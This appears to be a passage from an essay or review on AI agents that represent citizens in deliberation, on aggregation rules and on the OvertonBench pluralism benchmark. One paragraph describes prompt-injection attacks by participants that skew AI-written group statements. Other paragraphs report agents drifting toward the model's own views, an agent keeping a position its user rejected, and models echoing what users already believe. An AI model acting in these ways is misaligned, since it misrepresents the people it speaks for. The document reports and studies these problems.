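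These models are now long out of date. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the study's first author, repeats the results for the same six models without testing newer ones. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, which Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025. An agent passes if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person present. Jarrett and colleagues found that models trained for the task could come close to passing. An agent can pass this test despite misjudging the person if its errors don't affect the outcome, but a single error that tips a vote counts as a failure.

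### From an interview to a budget

Anthis and colleagues interview people about the question at hand instead of relying on their characteristics. They call their agents pluralistic agents. The agents' task is to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI policy. For privacy, the priorities are requiring consent before companies use personal data, limiting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and paying people for the use of their data. The process has four steps:

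1. An agent presents the four priorities and asks the person how to divide the money. It then asks two follow-up questions, but never asks for percentages.
2. Five agents, each representing a different person, discuss the budget in writing. Each sends one message per round.
3. After each round, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts a budget, which the others can criticise in the next round.
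4. The Policy Writer's last draft becomes the group's policy.

In this system, a language model determines how much weight each agent's argument gets, rather than a fixed voting rule like the one the Habermas Machine uses to choose a statement. No formula describes how the model combines the arguments, so the researchers had to find out by experiment what gives an agent influence.

They began with simulated people. A language model played 368 personas with invented life stories, and agents interviewed and represented them. In 1,000 discussions, the agents wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed because the agents already agreed.

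Ninety per cent of personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy, but 69 per cent also found it in the policy of a group that had not included their agent. Some rules were popular everywhere, such as requiring human approval for certain actions, which appeared in 916 of the 1,000 policies. The difference of about 22 percentage points therefore measures the effect of representation better than the 90 per cent does. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another, which makes disagreement harder to avoid.

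### Measuring influence

Let $p_j$ be the percentage that a persona wants to give priority $j$ and $g_j$ the percentage in the group's final budget. Anthis and colleagues measure their similarity as

$$100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{4}|p_j-g_j|$$

Suppose a persona and her group divide the privacy budget like this:

| Priority | Persona | Group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 40 | 25 | 15 |
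| Limits on surveillance | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Using less data | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Payment for data | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The differences add up to 30. Half of that is 15, so the similarity is 85. The formula halves the sum because each point moved from one priority to another is counted twice. Moving 15 per cent of the money would turn one budget into the other.

A high score doesn't prove that her agent had any influence. If the Policy Writer had ignored everybody and given each priority 25 per cent, the similarity would still have been 80. The researchers tested for influence in a set of 6,000 discussions in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models. On average, a persona's budget had a similarity of 75.0 to her own group's budget and 68.8 to those of other groups on the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore brought the result about 6 points closer to what she wanted.

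### The advantage of a pushy agent

The main experiment consisted of 5,947 discussions with models from five developers. Each persona gave its agent randomly chosen instructions. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated the persona's preferred percentages or spoke later in the round. It made no significant difference whether they relied on logical argument or emotional appeals.

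The same pattern appeared in the Gemini discussions, for which Anthis and colleagues give the size of each effect. The first two rows below extend their estimates across the full range of instructions:

| Difference between two agents | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Writes 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Has a cooperativeness score of 1 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| States the persona's percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 |
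| Exaggerates the percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Uses the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

If these effects are additive, a long-winded, uncooperative agent that states percentages gains nearly 9 points over a brief, obliging one that doesn't. Personas gained less, 6 points on average, from having an agent in the discussion. The 9-point gap is between the most extreme instructions, and real people's instructions would probably differ less. Still, knowing how to instruct an agent could matter about as much as having one.

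The choice of model creates another inequality. In the main experiment, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents based on any of the other four models, and those based on Mistral Large had less. If citizens brought their own agents to a public consultation, some would have more say just because they used a different company's product.

Some personas told their agents to demand far more than they wanted, such as 100 per cent for a priority they wanted at 60. In the main experiment this worked less well than stating the true figures, and in the Gemini discussions it worked no better. Participants would therefore lose nothing by being honest, whereas the egalitarian consensus rule tested on the Dutch energy data rewards exaggeration.

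An organiser could give every agent the same word limit and change the speaking order each round. Making agents equally cooperative is harder, because some people hold stronger views than others, and an agent that hides how strongly a person feels would misrepresent that person. Anthis and colleagues accept that detailed and firm opinions may justify a more assertive agent. But people without strong views can also tell their agents to be assertive.

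A hostile participant could write text that makes a language model follow the participant's instructions instead of the organiser's. This is called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-written group statements, using opinions from a British experiment in 2023. The attacks could amplify one view or suppress another, and their success depended on their rhetoric and on how opinion was divided.

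### What participants thought of their agents

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, one whose hypotheses they had published in advance, with 746 Americans. Each person tried three ways of making a budget, in random order and on three different topics:

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person joined the discussion themselves | 7.6 |
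| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person and spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | The Policy Writer interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

In the "direct" discussions, each participant talked with four AI agents playing personas, not with other citizens, and some found it hard to keep up with the agents. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare having an agent with joining a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly, but nobody had experienced one in the study.

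Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. They measured satisfaction in three ways, however, and the 68 per cent comes from the most favourable one:

| Measure | Agents' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
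| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three processes at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

(The leads are in standard deviations and rounded.)

The fairness questionnaire included questions about whether people had influence over the outcome and whether the process was free of bias. Direct discussion did not score significantly higher than agents. But it scored only 0.30 standard deviations higher than the single AI, so the gap for agents to close was small.

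Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. Their accuracy ratings explained almost none of the preference for taking part directly, so a more accurate agent might not satisfy people who want to speak for themselves. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

People whose agents were less cooperative liked having an agent more, compared with taking part directly. Citizens may therefore ask for assertive agents both because they like them and because such agents get better results. If everyone had an assertive agent, much of the advantage would presumably cancel out, and compromise might be harder to reach. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such agents.

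These ratings don't show whether the agents got people the budgets they wanted. Every participant had divided the money before each process, so researchers could in principle apply the similarity measure from the simulations to these results too. Anthis and colleagues note that such a simple task makes differences in group outcomes hard to identify. Jarrett and colleagues' test would also require the same person and their agent to discuss the same topic, but here each participant's three processes covered different topics.

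### When should an agent change its position?

Participants divided the money again after each process. Their allocations moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them, a statistically significant but small difference. It is unclear how much of either shift came from the discussion, because no group answered twice without a discussion in between, and the kidney surveys show that people change their answers anyway. Participants also followed their agents' discussions as they happened and rated them after each round. Someone who never read the discussion would probably learn less from it.

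An agent that sticks to the interview may therefore defend a view the person would have given up. Anthis and colleagues' instructions let an agent change the position it argues for, particularly if the discussion disproves the person's reasons or produces strong evidence against them. The agent must describe the new position as something the person might think, and may not claim that the person has changed their mind. It cannot accept or reject a proposal on the person's behalf.

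The sample interview shows how difficult this is to apply. A persona wants developers of AI for biology to document their safety tests and log risky queries, since a biological accident cannot be undone. Asked whether this would slow down urgent research, he answers that in a well-designed system, following the safety code takes seconds. If another agent argued convincingly that the logging would delay new medicines by months, that belief would be wrong, but he would still want to prevent accidents just as much. He might accept either looser rules or the delay. The interview doesn't settle which, because the interviewing agent never asked how much delay he would tolerate.

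The agent also has to judge whether the other agent's claim is true. If it changes position too easily, a more persuasive agent can talk it out of the views of the person it represents. The agent may also drift towards the language model's own leanings. Anthis and colleagues cite research by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions did this during a debate. An agent that seems to be updating its position on the person's behalf could be drifting in the same way.

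It seems safer for the agent to report new evidence to the person and ask about the trade-off. The instructions already let an agent mention information that it will share with the person it represents. But in the experiment, participants could not reply to or correct their agent after the interview. Asking again would also take more of people's time, which agents are supposed to save.

### Agents that act unattended

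Habermolt, a public website, takes delegation further. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* calls it the first public platform of its kind and says Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a research fellowship. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

An agent on Habermolt interviews its user and keeps notes in a text called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, so it may take part in a discussion the user does not know about. In each discussion, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one of its own. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, then picks a winner from the rankings.

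Opinions that agents write from memory tend to be alike. Low and colleagues compared opinions within the same discussion on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview about the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

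Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own view fills in where the memory lacks information about the user. The agents are instructed to say when the memory gives no clear signal on a topic, but that evidently did not prevent the repetition. The comparison is only suggestive because it includes just 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who ask for an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. Similar wording can also hide different positions. Even so, the result favours Anthis and colleagues' approach of interviewing people about each topic, although this takes more of the participants' time.

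### Representative or usable statements

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the platform's discussions. They wanted statements that agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. They conclude that these aims conflict, because specific proposals lose some agents' support. Two language models acted as judges:

| Measure and method | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
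|---|---|---|
| Representativeness: the platform's vote | 62% | 93% |
| Representativeness: one model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% |
| Usefulness for policy (1 to 5): the platform's vote | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Usefulness for policy (1 to 5): one model, told to be specific | 3.9 | 2.9 |

(Representativeness is how often the judge thought that a statement suited an agent better than a standard summary did.)

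Both judges found the specific statements more useful and the platform's winners more representative, but they disagreed about the size of the trade-off. The specific statements were much less representative according to GPT-5.4 mini, but only slightly less according to Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges also worked from what agents had written, so a statement could score well and still not suit a user whose agent had misunderstood them. Asking the users would help to settle how large the trade-off is and whether the statements suit them.

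### Who corrects the agent?

Habermolt's users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. Once a week, it emails each user one of the agent's recent actions to review, prioritizing those that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent the user. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the low number of revisions is not evidence that the agents were accurate.

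The few corrections users made show what can go wrong. Some users toned down exaggerated claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a position that the agent had left out, and one could not understand the opinion and asked for simpler language. Another objected to an opinion in favour of world government because central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent rewrote the opinion to acknowledge this failure but still supported world government, and the user gave up.

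Two further problems affect even users who make corrections. First, the platform cannot distinguish a user who is fixing the agent's mistake from one who has changed their mind, though Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. The distinction matters because a mistake should also be corrected in earlier discussions, while an opinion the user held at the time can stay. Second, correcting the agent's memory currently affects only what it writes from then on. Users have to find and fix older opinions one by one, and more active agents have more of them.

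The user is the obvious person to correct an agent, but a system that acts in people's absence can't depend on them to check everything. An organiser could treat opinions written without the user's involvement as provisional until the user approves them, but this would exclude many of the people whom agents were meant to bring in. A less drastic option is to calculate the result twice, with all the opinions and with only the approved ones. If the winner changes, the decision depends on unapproved opinions, and the organiser can ask those users to confirm them before acting on the result.

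## The cases compared: aggregation rules and tests of faithfulness

Even if every agent represented its user perfectly, the result would still depend on the rule that combines their views. The same is true when people vote directly.

### One population, several rules

Suppose 100 citizens vote on three statements, A, B and C. They fall into two opinion groups of 60 and 40 people. Each citizen agrees with exactly one of A and B, and some also agree with C.

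| Statement | Agree in the group of 60 | Agree in the group of 40 | Total | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 (90%) | 4 (10%) | **58** | 0.09 |
| B | 6 (10%) | 36 (90%) | 42 | 0.09 |
| C | 33 (55%) | 22 (55%) | 55 | **0.30** |

(The bridging score here is simply the product of the two agreement rates, without the small correction that Polis adds.)

A ranks first under plain approval, and C ranks first under the bridging score. An organiser who can publish two statements and wants as many people as possible to agree with at least one would choose A and B, which cover all 100 people. A and C would cover at most 86.

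Plain approval gives every citizen the same influence and leaves the fewest people on the losing side. It suits decisions where people who lose one vote may win a later one. But 36 of the 42 people who reject A belong to the smaller group, and if that group loses on every question, its members have little reason to accept the procedure.

The bridging score gives the two groups equal weight. More people reject C than reject A (45 against 42), but C's rejection rate is the same in both groups. Equal weighting suits a text that will apply to both groups, such as principles for a chatbot that everybody uses. If the software had put all 100 people in one group, the score would be the approval rate, and A would win.

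Publishing A and B leaves nobody out, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It suits a briefing for people who will go on to negotiate, but not a town that has to act on one statement. Balanced justified representation, the guarantee behind the chatbot slate, doesn't require this pair. On a slate of two, a group needs 50 members to have a claim to representation, and B has only 42 supporters. On a slate of three, 34 would be enough.

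A chatbot answers the same question many times, so it can also vary its answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that keep several models with different preferences and pick one at random. If 58 per cent of people prefer answer A and 42 per cent prefer B, giving the answers in those proportions would mirror the population, but users would get the answer they agree with only about 51 per cent of the time on average.

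A random draw can also settle cases where majority preferences form a cycle. For the three residents who disagreed about the empty plot, what Halpern and colleagues call a maximal lottery gives the park, the library and housing a one-in-three chance each. A chatbot could give all three answers over many conversations, but a town with one plot would have to accept the result of a single draw.

### What axioms add

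Social choice theorists also judge rules by axioms, properties that a rule should have whatever people's opinions are. Arrow's five requirements are an example. Axioms matter for AI because training a model on many people's comparisons is a way of combining votes. Halpern and colleagues show that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's answers, with a separate score for each option and unlimited data, ranks the options exactly as a Borda count would. This method therefore favours broadly acceptable options, which critics say gives bland ones an advantage.

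Usually there are too many options for separate scores. Software then calculates scores from features, using a single set of weights, so that it can also score options nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar methods can then violate two basic axioms:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the result does too.
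- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority preferences form a ranking that some set of weights could produce, the result is that ranking.

Their proof uses six options, but four are enough to show the problem. Suppose three residents compare four housing plans. Residents 1 and 2 value each home at 1 point and each tree at 2. Resident 3 values each home at −1 and doesn't care about trees. Each of them judges all six pairs, and software fits one Bradley–Terry model to the 18 answers:

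| Plan | Homes | Trees | Value to residents 1 and 2 | Value to resident 3 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 300 | 100 | 500 | −300 | 1.20 |
| X | 200 | 100 | 400 | −200 | 0.87 |
| Y | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0.329 |
| Z | 99 | 1 | 101 | −99 | 0.327 |

All three residents prefer Z to Y. Residents 1 and 2 value the extra tree more than the lost home, and resident 3 prefers having one fewer home. Yet the fitted model ranks Y above Z, because it gives 100 homes a weight of 0.33 and 100 trees only 0.21. Y and Z are so similar that this comparison hardly affects the weights, which mostly reflect the five comparisons between very different plans. The model also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking (W, X, Z, Y), which the weights of residents 1 and 2 would produce.

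A mistake over one tree is minor, but the same weights can cause a much larger one in a new case. If the town later has to choose between 150 homes without trees and 50 homes with 100 trees, all three residents would prefer the second plan, but the model would score the first higher, 0.49 to 0.37.

The food charity's rule avoids this problem because it fits separate weights for each person and then holds a vote, so if every model ranks one recipient highest, the Borda count does too. The kidney tie-breaker pooled everyone's answers but gave each type of patient its own score. The problem arises when one model with shared features is trained on answers from many people who disagree, which is the usual way to train language models on human feedback. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to models more complex than weighted sums.

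Ge and colleagues also offer a rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers only the options that some set of weights could put first, and chooses the one that wins the most majority comparisons. It fills the other places in the same way, without contradicting any unanimous preference. In the example, it returns the majority's ranking. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and don't show how often real systems go wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated the two axioms less often than the standard method on both synthetic and real data.

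Another weakness is that adding a paraphrase of one answer can change the scores of the others, and language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Somebody still has to define "close", much as Anthropic's staff had to decide which public statements to merge.

The number of questions each person answers also limits which aggregation rules can be used. Suppose one town is evenly split over whether to have more or fewer homes, and hardly anyone there cares about trees. Another town is evenly split over whether to have more or fewer trees, and hardly anyone there cares about homes. If each resident answers only one question, every question splits both towns about evenly, so an organiser who wants to avoid a divisive plan cannot tell whether homes or trees divide the town.

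Asking each resident two questions would reveal the difference between the two towns. The first is whether they prefer more homes with more trees to fewer of both, and the second is whether they prefer more homes with fewer trees to fewer homes with more trees. Nearly everyone in the first town would give the same answer to both questions, while nearly everyone in the second would give opposite answers.

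*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average satisfaction, but not to tell how unequally that satisfaction is spread, however many people answer. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and a single question about whether a preference is strong is almost always enough too. The proof assumes that people's preferences follow weighted sums of features and that organisers can construct a comparison for any mix of those features. It also requires knowing which answers came from the same person, which AI developers typically don't keep track of.

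All these results take people's answers as given, so they can't recover a priority that the questions failed to capture. Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities directly, in text and structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret the comparisons people make.

### The cases side by side

The pilots differ in much more than their aggregation rules. Where the duration is unknown, the table counts tasks instead.

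| Case | Participants | Time or tasks per person | Did citizens talk to each other? | Form of the model | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity | 23 | Several sessions over a year | Individual sessions | Weights for each person | Borda count, weighted by role |
| Kidney tie-breaker | 289 | 28 comparisons | No | A score for each type of patient | Pooled Bradley–Terry model |
| Repeated kidney surveys | 52 and 404 | Up to 10 sessions of 60 comparisons | No | Weights for each person | None |
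| Dutch energy consultation | 876 of 1,376 | One online survey | No | A ranking of five values for each person | Adjustable consensus, or several agreements |
| Brazilian policy choices | 267 | About 33 comparisons | No | Language models that predict choices | None |
| Public constitution | 1,002 | About 38 votes | No | 75 unranked principles | Bridging score |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study | About 1,000 | 5 to 20 prompts | No | Proposed changes to a written document | Search for patterns, then staff review |
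| Moral graph | 500 | 15 minutes (median) | No | Graph of 85 values cards | Majority vote on each arrow, then PageRank |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 | About 15 minutes per question | Only through software | One statement per group | Schulze method |
| Chatbot slate | 100, then 100 new raters | One survey | No | Five statements | Proportional slate |
| Swiss assembly | 40 | Four days | Yes | Written proposals | Discussion and votes |
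| Pluralistic agents | 746 | Three budgets | No, only with AI agents | One agent per person | A language model drafts the budget |
| Habermolt | 159 agents | Up to the user | Only through agents | One agent per person | Schulze method |

The Swiss assembly is the only case that relied on conversation between citizens, and it produced no model that software could apply. The projects with the most structured models had people answer alone. No model in the table both records trade-offs and comes from people who have argued about them face to face.

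The next table shows which of the five tests each project ran and the results. A dash means that no such test seems to exist for that case.

| Case | Recognition | Prediction | Stability | Proportion | Carry-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity | 15 people each chose one of two models of themselves | 83% of new answers; no baseline | — | — | Simulated: food spread more evenly |
| Kidney tie-breaker | — | — | — | — | Simulated: favoured patients matched nearly twice as often |
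| Repeated kidney surveys | — | More errors for people with unstable answers | Usual answer given 86% of the time on a hard pair | — | — |
| Dutch energy consultation | — | — | — | Several agreements fit people better than one, partly by design | — |
| Brazilian policy choices | — | 77% of choices | — | — | — |
| Public constitution | — | — | — | About 72% support needed in both opinion groups | Less social bias; no measure of whether the model follows the principles |
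| OpenAI's Model Spec study | — | Existing Spec matched people about 80% of the time; no baseline | — | — | Some changes adopted in the Spec |
| Moral graph | 89% felt well represented | — | — | — | — |
| Habermas Machine | Final statement preferred to own text in two-thirds of rounds | Better than a larger general-purpose model | — | Minority's weight slightly above its share | — |
| Chatbot slate | — | Typically within one step on a five-point scale | — | 75 of 100 new people perfectly represented | — |
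| Swiss assembly | Satisfaction of 10.4 out of 11 | — | — | — | — |
| Pluralistic agents | Most people found their agent accurate | — | — | — | Simulated: budget 6 points closer to the person's own |
| Habermolt | — | — | — | — | — |

Of the 65 cells, 44 are empty, and no project ran more than three of the tests. The projects can't be ranked by their headline figures, because those figures come from different tests. The moral graph's 89 per cent measures how people felt about a process, while the food charity's 83 per cent measures how often software correctly guessed people's answers.

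The rarest test is of stability, or whether people give the same answers when asked again. Only the kidney researchers ran it, in surveys that were not used in any working system. Without it, prediction scores are hard to interpret. The charity's model matched 83 per cent of its volunteers' answers, but nobody knows how many of those answers the volunteers would have repeated. If they would have repeated only 85 per cent, the model did almost as well as could be expected, but if they would have repeated 99 per cent, it missed a good deal.

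The carry-through column has five entries, but three are simulations and one records changes to a document. Only the public constitution led to a trained model whose behaviour researchers compared with another model's. In the proportion column, the tests for the Dutch and constitution cases don't show how demographic minorities fared, because software grouped people by their answers.

### What the organisers decide

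An aggregation rule applies only after organisers have settled who votes and on what. In the population of 100, C can't win unless somebody writes it. If the organisers had recruited 50 people from each group, A and B would each have 50 supporters and C would have 55, so even plain approval would pick C.

Organisers usually set both the question and the range of possible answers. In the Brazilian study, for example, a policy that neither candidate had proposed could not win. The Swiss members chose their own issues, but within a subject the organisers had set.

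Every sample left some people out. The people who ate the charity's food had no vote, OpenAI's participants had to read English, and most people invited to the Swiss assembly did not reply.

Examples can steer participants even when they are free to write anything, as Anthropic's seed statements and the kidney survey's mention of age probably did. Participants have more difficulty noticing the prompts given to language models, but these prompts shaped the moral graph's stories, the Habermas Machine's drafts and the agents' output on people's behalf.

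The organisers usually made the final edit as well. In the Dutch case they dropped the rarer values, and for the Model Spec they decided which changes to adopt. But organisers can hand over some of this control. The charity's participants proposed how much each group's vote should count, and the Swiss members supervised the last changes to their report.

### OvertonBench: do a model's answers represent people who disagree?

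Asking people with different views whether they recognise their own in an AI model's answers can test proportion and carry-through together. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built OvertonBench to do this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents every opinion in the Overton window, the range that counts as reasonable in public debate. It distinguishes this from adopting a particular view on request and from giving each answer as often as a population would.

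The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person got three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. For each question, they:

1. wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters;
2. rated answers by eight language models, from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented");
3. voted on at least ten views written by others.

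Software then grouped people by their votes, much as Polis does. An answer covers a group's view if the group rates it at least 4 on average, and the score is the share of views covered. On gun control, for example, the software found six views. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61 per cent of people) and one mixed position (5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each view by the number of people who hold it, and would give the same answer about 0.66.

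The score favors quite different answers from a bridging rule. Suppose, in the population of 100, people rate an answer 5 if they agree with it and 1 if they don't. Statement A averages 4.6 in the larger group and 1.4 in the smaller, so it scores 0.5. The bridging winner, C, averages 3.2 in both groups and scores 0. An answer that explains both A and B could score 1.

| | All views count equally | Views weighted by people |
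|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Baseline: one view covered per question (the largest, in the weighted version) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Views covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The models typically covered more than one view, but only DeepSeek V3 beat the weighted baseline, so the others often failed to cover even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them. The cut-off is also strict. If everyone rated an answer either 5 or 1, three-quarters of the group would have to feel fully represented to meet it. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

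Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted on the questions shared with an earlier study of political slant (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance, but it makes sense to distinguish coverage from apparent neutrality, because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while representing hardly anybody.

Testing both the model trained on the public constitution and the one trained on Anthropic's with OvertonBench would show whether public input made the answers more representative. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated the public-constitution method this way. A low score wouldn't necessarily mean that the moral graph had failed, because its designers want a model to act on the wisest value rather than list every view.

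More coverage isn't always an improvement. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the score rises with every view added, even though including one group's view may lower another group's approval and longer answers are harder to read. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns of false balance if the window of reasonable views is too wide. OvertonBench runs this risk because it treats any group the software finds as holding a reasonable view.

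Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each person's ratings from their written view and their ratings of other answers. The predicted ratings ranked the models much as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) advises checking automated judges against people, particularly on views the judge may represent poorly. Those are also the views that a model is most likely to leave out.

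A model that covers a wide range of views on a neutral question may not keep doing so through a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once they have information about what the user believes. A model could therefore represent a divided public well on a benchmark and still give each user mostly the views they already hold.
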